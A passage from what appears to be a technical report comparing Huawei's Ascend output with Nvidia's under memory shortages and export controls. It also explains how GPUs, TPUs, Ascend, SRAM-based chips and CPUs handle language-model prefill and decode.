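Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei's production would fall from 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026. Epoch AI has nearly the same figure for 2025 and is no more optimistic about Chinese HBM. SemiAnalysis thought CXMT could supply about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, while Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs, with four stacks each, implies a need for fewer than 1 million.

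The two forecasts differ mainly in how they treat stockpiled foreign memory and slower memory. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025 and assumed no further smuggling. They also dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and large inference services. But half of Epoch AI's total depends on slower memory, which Huawei was able to use by designing the 950PR for prefill. Tom's Hardware describes the 950PR as the chip China's largest technology companies most want to buy.

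Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, called the 950PR's memory proprietary, low-cost HBM in a 2025 speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. But Epoch AI believes it is closer to LPDDR, the memory used in phones, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM. LPDDR would better explain how Huawei could plan 750,000 chips while CXMT was making so little HBM.

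Huawei's plans broadly support Epoch AI's total. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, and IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* described a similar plan. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion. That is 60% growth, compared with nearly 90% in Epoch AI's unit count. The difference makes sense if the cheaper 950PR accounts for much of the increase in units.

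More recent evidence suggests that 1.5 million may be too high. In October 2026 Xu told reporters that not many 950PRs were on the market yet. Systems built from the 950DT were still in testing, and he expected volume deliveries at the end of the year or early in 2027, according to *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news site 界面新闻. Huawei may be making the chips now and shipping the systems later, but 320,000 950DTs in 2026 looks optimistic.

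Reports on CXMT also give reason for doubt. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cited a South Korean report that CXMT's HBM3 was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production in 2026. In September The Investor, a South Korean business site, cited a report that CXMT had begun making a newer type, HBM3E, but in small quantities and with low yields. Without any 950DTs, Huawei's total would be about 720,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of Nvidia's. Losing them would therefore change the comparison with Nvidia little, but it would affect Huawei's customers. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole year.

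### Forecasts to 2028 and 2030

For later years, Epoch AI's main forecast counts only chips with Chinese HBM. Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. That is only slightly more than its 2026 total, because most of CXMT's growth over those two years only replaces the lost stockpile and the forecast leaves out slower memory and smuggling.

Epoch AI divided Nvidia's lead over this Chinese-HBM output into two parts:

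| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

China's chip shortage in 2026 is almost entirely due to a lack of memory. By 2028 China should have much more memory, but Huawei will get only a ninth as much computing power from each gigabyte as Nvidia. Huawei could put less memory in each chip, but it would then need more processor dies, and SMIC's capacity might become the limit. Nvidia's lead is smaller for work that depends on memory bandwidth, such as decode, where it falls from 71 times in 2026 to 32 times in 2028.

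More HBM would therefore help Huawei, but not enough to catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI tested an implausible case in which Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI made a rougher calculation for 2030. It assumed that Chinese companies will process 2 million DRAM wafers a month, more than the 1.4 million in other estimates, and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, at most 18% of what Nvidia is projected to make in 2028. The calculation relies on guesses about the Ascend 980, a chip for which Huawei has published no specifications.

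### Huawei's roadmap and LogicFolding

Huawei plans to double its chips' arithmetic performance with each generation, and it has brought forward the next one, the Ascend 960. In September 2025 Xu promised it for the end of 2027. A year later, AsiaOne reported, Huawei announced that the 960DT, a version for decode and training, would arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR, a version for prefill, in the third quarter. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) gives the dates for the two generations after that.

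| Chip | Planned launch | Peak 8-bit rate | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | End of 2026 | 1 petaflop | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 petaflops | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 4 petaflops | 14.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | Not published | Not published |

The earlier launch would reduce Nvidia's projected lead. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's lead in peak 4-bit arithmetic per chip would grow from about 7 times with the B300 to 17.5 times in 2027 with Rubin. The 2027 figure compares Rubin with the Ascend 950. Against a 960DT with twice the 950's performance, the lead would be about 9 times.

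But launching the chip earlier does not increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the 960DT has 288 gigabytes, three times as much as the smaller 950DT. With the same amount of HBM, Huawei could therefore make only a third as many 960DTs as 950DTs. Each 960DT is twice as fast, so total computing power would fall by a third. Huawei has also reduced the largest planned system of linked 960s from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Experts cited by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN in *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) blamed shortages of HBM and production capacity.

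SMIC cannot shrink transistors enough to provide the promised doublings in performance. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 960 to use the same process as the 950, and the 970's process to be only about 20% denser. Huawei will therefore have to put more silicon in each package, either by using larger dies, which lowers the yield, or by using more dies, which makes packaging harder.

Huawei's longer-term answer is LogicFolding, which splits a processor between two stacked layers of silicon so that signals take short vertical routes instead of long ones across the die. Hybrid bonding joins the layers by pressing tiny copper pads directly together, which allows far more connections than solder. China can still import most of the equipment for this, and the Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding.

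Huawei is introducing LogicFolding in phone processors first, in 2026. It reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint, and either 41% lower power or a 13% higher peak clock speed, depending on how the chip runs. The first Ascend with LogicFolding, the 990, is not due until 2030.

The yield formula helps explain the wait, because a stack works only if both layers do. With the defect density in Epoch AI's example, about half the stacks of two 137-square-millimetre dies would work, but only 1% or 2% of stacks of two 800-square-millimetre dies. Testing the dies before bonding them would avoid some of this waste. Heat is another problem, since a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend draws hundreds. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack much denser dies in its Feynman GPUs in 2028, so LogicFolding may not narrow the gap with Nvidia even if it succeeds.

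### A worldwide shortage

Memory is also scarce for buyers who are not restricted by export controls. Wang and colleagues estimate that global supply of DRAM, the memory used in both HBM and ordinary servers, falls short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026. They expect the shortfall to grow to roughly 10% to 15% in 2027, and it could last through 2028 because new factories take years to build.

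DRAM contract prices rose 58–63% in the second quarter of 2026, and those of NAND, the flash memory used for storage, rose 70–75%, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce that Borecraft relays. The average selling price of the Chinese memory maker CXMT rose 63%, 68% and 57% in the three quarters before that, to more than four times its mid-2025 level. Buying Chinese memory therefore saves little, as CXMT charged only 5–10% less than Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in early 2026.

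Accelerator prices have also risen. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a tight supply of components, and The Straits Times carried a report that Nvidia's customers had been notified of AI-related price rises of more than 15%. Even Nvidia, which Epoch AI assumes takes 52% of the world's HBM in 2026, is reportedly considering versions of its Rubin Ultra GPU with as little as 192 gigabytes of memory, down from the 1 terabyte it first planned. Google, Amazon, AMD and all other buyers would share the remaining 48% of the HBM supply. A small national chip project, with modest orders and no long-term contract, is probably among the last to get any.

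Packaging also limits chip supply. In 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, blamed the shortage of AI chips on the company's packaging capacity. TSMC has since expanded that capacity, but packages are also growing. The largest on its roadmap go from 5.5 times the area of a single lithography exposure in 2026 to 14 times in 2028, so each chip uses more of the capacity.

Xu argues that China's bottlenecks are largely the same as the world's. He expects global supply to catch up with demand around 2029, and China's supply to do so somewhat later. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI attribute Huawei's shortage mainly to export controls. Samsung's sales just before the controls took effect support this view, since Chinese companies could buy 7 million HBM stacks in a month. But Samsung had spare HBM then because it was struggling to sell it to Western chip companies. If the United States lifted its controls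 now, Huawei would have to compete with Nvidia for memory that is already in short supply.

Huawei's shortage also limits what other countries can buy from it. Xu said Huawei serves Chinese customers first and has supplied only very small quantities of chips to a few countries that badly need them. Even a government willing to accept the legal risk of using Ascend chips may therefore be unable to get many.

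### Which alternatives avoid HBM

Most of the well-known alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs depend on the same memory.

| Hardware | Memory | Bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU, seventh generation | HBM | 7.4 TB/s |
| AMD MI325X | HBM | 6 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | HBM | 4 TB/s |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | HBM | 3.7 TB/s |
| Amazon Trainium2 | HBM | 2.9 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably similar to LPDDR | 1.6 TB/s |
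| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | GDDR7, as in gaming cards | 1.6 TB/s |
| Server CPU with 12 channels | DDR5 | about 0.5 TB/s |

A country that switches from Nvidia to TPUs, Trainium or Gaudi gains another supplier but still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A country that designs its own accelerator for large models also needs HBM, unless it accepts much lower bandwidth. Hardware without HBM is best suited to prefill and small models. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which has no HBM, matches Huawei's 950PR in both peak 4-bit arithmetic and bandwidth.

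The memory shortage also affects hardware that does not use HBM, because LPDDR, GDDR and DDR5 are all kinds of DRAM, and HBM production takes wafers away from them. Micron has said that HBM3E uses about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as DDR5. New CPU servers with a terabyte or more of DDR5 have therefore become much more expensive. The main exception is older GPUs and servers that a country already owns, because their memory is already installed.

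## How non-GPU accelerators work and which tasks suit them

AI models spend most of their time multiplying matrices. One matrix holds the model's parameters and the other holds the data passing through it. To get each number in the result, the chip takes a row of one matrix and a column of the other, multiplies them pair by pair and adds up the products. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications and about as many additions. But the two matrices contain only 2 million numbers, so the chip uses each one 1,000 times.

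Fetching a number from memory takes far more time and energy than multiplying it. A fast chip therefore fetches each number once and keeps it near the arithmetic units for as long as it is needed. AI chips differ mainly in how they do this and in how much the programmer has to plan in advance.

### GPUs and TPUs

Even a GPU gets most of its AI performance from specialised units. Nvidia's H100 contains 132 largely independent processors, each with 128 general-purpose cores and four tensor cores, which only multiply small blocks of matrices. The program cuts large matrices into tiles, copies the tiles into a processor's local memory and passes them to the tensor cores. The tensor cores can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 67 trillion 32-bit operations for the general-purpose cores.

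A GPU's general-purpose parts make it flexible. Each of the H100's processors keeps up to 2,048 threads (separate strands of a program) ready to run. When one group of threads is waiting for memory, the hardware switches to another. Irregular code therefore often runs reasonably well without much tuning. However, the general-purpose parts use silicon and power that could have gone into more multipliers.

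Google's TPU spends more of its area on multiplication. It uses a systolic array, a grid of multipliers in which each cell connects only to its neighbours. The first TPU, from 2015, had a grid of 256 by 256, and worked as follows:

1. The chip loads one parameter into each cell, where it stays.
2. Data enter at the left edge and move one cell to the right at each tick of the clock.
3. Each cell multiplies the passing number by its parameter, adds the running total from the cell above and sends the new total down.
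4. The finished sums leave at the bottom.

A number that enters the grid takes part in 256 multiplications on its way across, and the chip has to read it only once.

The grid's main weakness is its fixed size. A matrix 300 columns wide needs two passes through a 256-column grid, and the second pass uses only 44 columns, so 41% of the capacity across the two passes is unused. Loading parameters also takes time, so the grid needs a long stream of data to run efficiently. Google's compiler plans the movement of data before the program runs, and works best when the sizes of all matrices are known in advance. A model whose matrices change size from one request to the next may need padding or repeated compilation.

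### Huawei's Ascend

An Ascend core divides the work between several kinds of unit. Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 351x*, part of its documentation for programmers, describes them:

- **The cube unit** multiplies two 16-by-16 blocks of 16-bit numbers in one clock cycle, which takes 4,096 multiplications. With 8-bit numbers it does twice as many.
- **Vector units**, two for each cube unit, do the steps between matrix multiplications, such as adding or rescaling long lists of numbers.
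- **Memory-transfer engines** move blocks of data between the main memory and a series of small buffers beside the arithmetic units.

Liao, a Huawei chip architect, presented the same basic design at the Hot Chips conference in 2019. According to Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, technical notes that draw on Huawei's white paper, the Ascend 950 has 36 cube units and 72 vector units. Huawei also sells versions with 32 or 28 working cube units.

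A 16-wide block fits irregularly sized matrices better than a 256-wide grid does. A 300-column matrix, for example, needs only four columns of padding. But the chip uses each number in fewer multiplications before fetching it from a buffer again, so the transfer engines must move more data.

These accelerators are difficult to program. Their transfer engines and arithmetic units run independently, so the program has to signal when a block of data has arrived and when the chip may overwrite it. Huawei warns that mismatched signals can produce abnormal results or make the next operation time out. On a GPU, the hardware does more of this coordination. Each buffer also has its own rules for data layout and alignment.

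Huawei made the 950 more like a GPU. Each vector core can now run up to 2,048 threads, and Xu said the chip can read memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512. Both changes help with scattered data, such as the tables behind online recommendations, but they don't make the cube unit more flexible.

Unusual operations remain a weak point. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MindVL*, trained a model for images and text on Ascends and found that convolution, a standard operation in image processing, ran inefficiently, so they rewrote it as matrix multiplication. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, notes that Ascend's inference software has no compiler that builds new routines while a model runs. If Huawei's library lacks a suitable routine, the model runs operations one at a time, which is slower.

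### Trainium and Gaudi

Amazon's Trainium2 has eight cores. Each has a 128-by-128 systolic array, vector and scalar units, and eight small programmable processors for operations the other units can't do. As with the Ascend, software has to manage the on-chip memory explicitly.

Intel's Gaudi 3 does matrix arithmetic in eight engines, each with a 256-by-256 grid, and also has 64 programmable vector processors. Its peak rate is the same for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas most other chips double their peak rate when the length of the numbers is halved. On Gaudi 3, using 8-bit numbers only saves memory and bandwidth, though this still helps with decode. The chip also has 24 built-in Ethernet ports, so a buyer can connect many chips with ordinary network switches.

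Both chips suit large, regular models whose architectures change slowly. A research group that invents new types of layer every month would spend much of its time writing low-level code to run them on these chips.

### Cerebras and Groq: memory on the chip

A few companies avoid HBM by storing parameters in SRAM, memory made on the processor die. SRAM is extremely fast but takes up a lot of silicon.

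Cerebras turns an entire wafer into one processor instead of cutting it into dies. Its WSE-3 measures 46,225 square millimetres, about 57 times the area of an H100's die. It has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM with a total bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes a second. A wafer that size always has defects, so Cerebras includes spare cores and routes data around the faulty ones.

Groq's first chip is an ordinary-sized die with only 0.23 gigabytes of SRAM, which it reads at 80 terabytes a second. Groq's compiler schedules every movement of data to the exact clock cycle, so the chip needs no hardware to resolve conflicts or predict which data will come next. However, everything about the program must be known in advance.

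Cerebras and Groq chips are limited by their memory capacity. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Holding them would take 16 Cerebras wafers or more than 2,900 first-generation Groq chips, while eight of Huawei's 950DTs would be enough.

In return, a single user gets answers very quickly. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured more than 2,500 tokens a second for one user of Llama 4 Maverick on Cerebras hardware in May 2025. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. An H100 would take about 5 milliseconds to read those parameters at 8 bits, which limits it to about 200 tokens a second if each pass through the model produces one token. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, which suggests it sees value in the approach.

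Groq's first chip was made on an old 14-nanometre process and needed neither scarce memory nor a leading-edge factory, so the design is of interest to countries short of both. However, the chip is still subject to export controls, because its peak of 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000, above the threshold of 4,800.

### The roofline model

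Engineers use a simple formula, called the roofline model, to estimate how fast a chip can run a given task:

speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" is the amount of arithmetic the task does for each byte it reads from memory. If that number is low, the arithmetic units wait for data and the chip runs at the speed of its memory. If it is high, the arithmetic is the limit. The crossover comes where the two are equal, so dividing peak arithmetic by bandwidth shows how many operations per byte a chip needs to stay busy. At 8-bit precision:

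- The Ascend 950PR needs about 625 (1,000 trillion operations ÷ 1.6 trillion bytes).
- The H100 needs about 590 (1,979 ÷ 3.35).
- The Ascend 950DT needs about 250 (1,000 ÷ 4).

The Huawei figures are based on the round number of 1 petaflop that Xu announced in 2025. Using the white paper's final specifications, which Lockwood lists, changes them slightly, to 574 for the best 950PR and 258 for the best 950DT.

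A language model's operations per byte depend mainly on how many tokens it processes together. An 8-bit parameter takes up one byte, and each token needs two operations per parameter, so processing one token takes 2 operations per byte and processing 1,000 together takes 2,000.

Prefill processes thousands of tokens at a time, so it easily passes the crossover where arithmetic speed, rather than memory bandwidth, becomes the limit. Decode for a single user performs 2 operations per byte read from memory, so it uses 0.3% of an H100's peak arithmetic.

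The formula gives an upper limit on speed. It leaves out network delays, inefficient software and the time spent on small operations between matrix multiplications, so real speeds are lower.

### The limit on decoding speed

DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, a chip has to read 37 gigabytes from memory to generate one token for one user. A 950DT reads 4 terabytes a second, so each token takes at least 9.25 milliseconds and the chip can't exceed about 108 tokens a second. A 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes a second and can't exceed about 43. Memory bandwidth sets both limits, so faster arithmetic would not raise them.

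No single Ascend can hold all 671 gigabytes, so operators split the model across several chips, which read their parts at the same time. Eight 950DTs could in theory generate 865 tokens a second for one user, ignoring the time they spend exchanging data. Operators can also speed up generation by storing parameters in 4 bits instead of 8, which halves the data the chips must read but may reduce quality. Another option is to have a small model guess the next few tokens and the main model check them in a single pass.

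Batching raises the number of operations per byte, though it doesn't make any one user's answer faster. For a model that uses all its parameters for every token, the operations per byte are twice the number of users. Keeping a 950DT's arithmetic units busy would take 125 users at a time, compared with 295 for an H100 and 313 for a 950PR.

Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches because users' tokens go to different experts. Each layer of DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to eight of 256 experts. If the choices were random, a batch of eight users would use about 22% of the experts, and a batch of 100 would use about 96%. At first, therefore, adding users mostly means reading more experts' weights from memory. Each expert receives an average of one token for every 32 users in the batch, so averaging 125 tokens per expert would take about 4,000 users. This is why operators run such models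 on large groups of closely connected chips.

Batching has two other limits. The model keeps a separate cache of each user's conversation and has to read it for every new token, so long conversations fill the memory and use up bandwidth. Larger batches also make each user wait longer.

Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, measured the trade-off between response speed and total output. They ran DeepSeek-R1 on Huawei's older Ascend 910C chips, with prompts of about 4,000 tokens. With a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, each chip generated 1,943 tokens a second across all users, which implies about 97 users per chip. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, it generated 538, which implies about eight. The tighter limit gave users answers more than three times as fast but cut each chip's output by more than two-thirds.

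The results also fit the roofline model. In prefill, each chip processed 6,688 tokens a second, roughly a third of its peak arithmetic throughput, counting only calculations with the model's parameters. In decode, it used about a tenth of that peak. Zuo and colleagues compare the decoding speed with that of DeepSeek's service, where each Nvidia H800 generated 1,850 tokens a second. The two chips decoded at almost the same speed. They have almost the same memory bandwidth, although the H800 has about a third more 8-bit arithmetic throughput than the 910C. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek reported an average from a live service, while Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, ran a controlled test.

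### Why Huawei sells separate prefill and decode chips

The 950PR and 950DT have the same announced arithmetic rate, but the 950DT has 2.5 times the bandwidth. Under the roofline model, the 950DT is therefore 2.5 times as fast on tasks that perform fewer than 250 operations per byte, about 1.6 times as fast at 400, and equally fast above 625.

Prefill usually exceeds the upper figure. A 950DT doing prefill would leave much of its scarce HBM's bandwidth unused, while a 950PR loses little by having less bandwidth. Xu expects demand for prefill to grow because AI agents process increasingly long inputs.

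One drawback of splitting the work is that the cache has to move to a decode chip after prefill. DeepSeek-R1's cache takes up about 70 kilobytes per token at 16 bits, so a 10,000-token prompt produces 0.7 gigabytes. Sending that over one of the 950's 400-gigabit Ethernet links would take about 14 milliseconds, which the user would hardly notice.

A bigger risk is buying the two chips in the wrong proportion. At the speeds Zuo and colleagues measured, a service that reads 3.4 tokens for each one it writes needs equal numbers of prefill and decode chips. A coding agent that reads 20 for each one needs almost six times as many prefill chips as decode chips. If the work changes, some chips will sit idle. A general-purpose GPU can switch between the two stages, so a small national data centre with unpredictable users may be better off with one kind of chip for both stages.

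Huawei is keeping the split in its next generation, the Ascend 960. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reports that the 960PR will have twice the expected 4-bit performance. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a similar prefill chip, the Rubin CPX, which uses cheaper GDDR7 memory.

### Current accelerators compared

The table gives makers' peak rates for 8-bit arithmetic on dense matrices. The last column shows how many operations per byte each chip needs to stay busy.

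| Chip | Peak 8-bit rate (trillions a second) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 | 288 | 22 | 795 |
| AMD MI355X | 5,033 | 288 | 8 | 629 |
| Google TPU, seventh generation | 4,614 | 192 | 7.4 | 626 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 | 288 | 8 | 563 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 256 | 6 | 436 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,517 | 144 | 4.9 | 514 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 590 |
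| Intel Gaudi 3 | 1,835 | 128 | 3.7 | 496 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | 128 | 3.2 | 470 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,299 | 96 | 2.9 | 448 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 919 | 128 | 1.6 | 574 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 919 | 96 | 4 | 230 |
| Groq, first generation | 750 | 0.23 | 80 | 9 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 | 4 | 74 |

The 910C's memory figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, and its arithmetic rate is calculated from Zuo and colleagues' efficiency figures.

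A low number in the last column means that a chip's design favours decode, but not that the chip is fast. The B300 has twice the 950DT's bandwidth and can do almost five times as much arithmetic, so it is better at both prefill and decode. The H20 and the 950DT have the same bandwidth, so they have the same limit on decoding speed for one user. The 950DT can do three times as much arithmetic as the H20, which helps most in prefill and with very large batches.

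The 950DT in the table is the version Huawei lists for its Atlas 950 system, which has 64 chips per cabinet. Each chip has 96 gigabytes of memory, not the 144 that Xu announced. Huawei lists the smaller Atlas 650E server with eight 950DTs, each also with 96 gigabytes and running at about 804 trillion operations a second. Huawei's best version of the chip reaches 1,034 trillion and has 144 gigabytes, but neither product uses it.

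Huawei's totals also slightly overstate the chips' speed at matrix multiplication, because they include the vector units' arithmetic and matrix multiplication can use only the cube units. The two can be separated because only the cube units double their speed when numbers shrink from 16 bits to 8. On the best 950DT, the cube units account for about 974 trillion of the 1,034 trillion operations.

The 950PR draws a lot of power for its speed. Huawei sells a cut-down version on the Atlas 350 card. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) says the company markets the card for prefill. The card performs 804 trillion 8-bit operations a second and draws 600 watts, according to a Chinese report relayed by TrendForce. That is about 1.3 trillion operations a second per watt, less than half the H100's 2.8 trillion.

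The 950DT is only just reaching users. The first cluster built from it began operating in China in November 2026 and is meant for foreign customers, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported that Huawei planned to offer an Ascend 950 cloud service outside China from 30 November. Renting may therefore be the easiest way for other countries to try the chip.

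Early performance figures come from companies with an interest in the result. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) reports that the Chinese AI company MiniMax got 1,589 tokens a second from each 950DT. MiniMax says this matches rival models on Nvidia's GB300 systems, which use the B300 generation of GPU. But the comparison is between different models, and a model that reads less data per token will decode faster on any chip. MiniMax also moved part of the cache to solid-state drives to make up for limited HBM. The result shows that a model designed around the 950DT's weaknesses can run well on it, but not that the chip is as fast as Nvidia's.

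### Photonic, analogue and hard-wired chips

Some companies propose photonic chips, which multiply matrices by changing the brightness or phase of light beams and combining them. The American company Lightmatter published one of the best-documented tests in *Nature* in April 2025. Its processor ran BERT, a small language model from 2018, and ResNet18, an image classifier, with accuracy close to that of ordinary chips. It did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt. An H100 does 1.4 trillion per watt, so using light did not yet save energy. Converting signals between light and electronics uses much of the power.

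Light is much closer to large-scale use for connecting chips. Huawei's planned Atlas 960E system would use 5,500 optical units mounted close to the processors instead of 48,000 separate optical modules, according to Lockwood.

Analogue chips store each parameter as the electrical conductance of a tiny memory cell. A voltage across the cell produces a current proportional to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. The parameters stay in the cells, so the chip avoids fetching them from memory, which is the main use of time and energy in decoding. But electrical noise makes the results inexact, and converting them back to digital form takes energy. In 2023 IBM ran a speech-recognition model across five such chips with accuracy close to the digital version, but the model had only 45 million parameters, about 1/15,000 as many as DeepSeek-R1.

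In February 2026 the Canadian start-up Taalas introduced a hard-wired chip, which has the parameters of Meta's small language model Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. Taalas reported a speed of about 17,000 tokens a second for one user and opened a public demonstration. A 950DT running the same model at 8 bits could not exceed about 500 tokens a second if it generated one token per pass. To fit the model on the chip, Taalas had to reduce the parameters to between 3 and 6 bits, and it acknowledged that this made the answers worse.

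Taalas's chip can run only Llama 3.1, apart from small adjustments. The company says it can build a new model into the design in about two months by changing two layers of the chip, but Llama 3.1 was 19 months old when the chip appeared. A country might accept this limitation for a stable, heavily used service such as speech transcription or translation. The chip would be a poor choice for general AI capacity, because it becomes obsolete along with the model.

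Etched, an American start-up, takes a less extreme approach. Its Sohu chip can load different parameters but supports only transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. In June 2024, before it had sold any chips, Etched forecast that eight Sohus would generate more than 500,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

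## Running models on CPUs and older hardware

A CPU can run any language model that fits in its memory, because it can do the same calculations as a GPU, though fewer at a time. Its strength is memory capacity, since a server with two CPUs can hold a terabyte or more of ordinary DDR5. That is enough for the 671 gigabytes of DeepSeek-R1, which would not fit on eight H100s. Offices, universities and government data centres already own many CPU servers, and most of those CPUs fall below the US export thresholds.

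The difficulty is reading that memory fast enough. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the decode limit for one user as:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token

A modern server CPU with twelve memory channels can read about 600 gigabytes a second from memory. Generating each token with DeepSeek-R1 requires reading 37 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, so one CPU can generate at most about 16 tokens a second for one user. That is faster than most people read, but a reasoning model may generate 5,000 tokens before it starts its answer, which would take more than five minutes.

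Faster arithmetic would not help, because memory limits the speed. In an example from *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), a CPU needs 20 operations per byte read from memory to stay busy, but decoding for one user with 4-bit parameters provides only 4. Some CPUs have much faster memory, but it can depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Microsoft's HBv5 cloud servers use HBM to reach up to 7 terabytes a second, according to *Striking the Right Balance between Compute and Copy* (2025).

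### Matrix instructions

Intel has built Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) into its Xeon server processors since the fourth generation. *CoX-MoE* (2026) describes AMX as a set of registers called tiles, which each hold a small block of a matrix, and a unit that multiplies one tile by another. The older AVX-512 instructions work on one row of numbers at a time.

*DualPace* (2026) cites measurements of 20 trillion 16-bit operations a second on one generation of Xeon with AMX and 40 trillion on a later one, up to 4.5 and 9 times the speed of AVX-512, respectively. In the paper's own comparison, a small 12-core Xeon was about ten times slower than an RTX 4090 gaming card at the main matrix multiplications when using AMX, and nearly a hundred times slower when using AVX-512.

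AMX therefore helps with prefill and large batches but does little for a single user's decoding speed. AMD found the same pattern in August 2026 with a free software library for its own CPUs. The library made prefill up to 4.5 times as fast but did not change decoding speed.

Lenovo Press (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, at 16-bit precision on Xeon 6 processors with AMX. With up to eight users, the 72-core and 96-core processors generated nearly 30 tokens a second for each user and produced the first token within 0.2 seconds. With 128 users, the wait for the first token grew to about 2 seconds, or 4.8 seconds on a 32-core processor. Lenovo sells servers with these processors and did not test a GPU alongside them, but the single-user speed is plausible because a memory bandwidth of 600 gigabytes a second would limit a 16-gigabyte model to about 38 tokens a second.

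### Splitting a model between a CPU and a GPU

Mixture-of-experts models suit CPUs because they need a lot of memory but use only a little of it for each token. KTransformers, free software from researchers at Tsinghua University, divides such a model between a CPU and a GPU. For each layer of the model:

1. The GPU does the calculations that every token needs, including attention, which relates the token to earlier ones.
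2. The model chooses a few experts for the token.
3. The CPU, whose memory holds all the experts, reads the chosen ones and does their multiplications.
4. The CPU sends the result back to the GPU, which starts the next layer.

The model's experts stay in place, so only a few kilobytes cross the slow link between the two processors. With DeepSeek-R1, the CPU reads about 20 billion parameters per token instead of 37 billion.

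Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) improved on this approach in *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*. Their server had two AMD EPYC 9355 CPUs, 1.15 terabytes of DDR5 and two RTX 5090 gaming cards. It ran DeepSeek-R1 in its original 8-bit precision at 21.5 tokens a second. KTransformers reached 22 tokens a second on the same machine, but with the model compressed to about 4-bit precision.

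With six simultaneous users, whose tokens mostly need different experts, the server's total output rose only 1.6 times, to about 35 tokens a second, so each user got fewer than 6. *Activation-Aware Balancing of Fused CPU and GPU Expert Execution* (2026) found that in very large batches, once each expert handles 11 to 19 tokens at a time, arithmetic slows KTransformers' CPU code more than memory does.

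CPUs are too slow at prefill for long prompts, so Wang and colleagues copy the experts to the GPU layer by layer and do the arithmetic there. With this method, one card processed up to 1,200 tokens a second and two processed 1,800, compared with the roughly 500 that KTransformers' developers reported for a CPU with AMX. Copying more than 600 gigabytes of experts to one card takes about 10 seconds, so the system still processes prompts of up to 4,000 tokens on the CPU.

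### Quantisation

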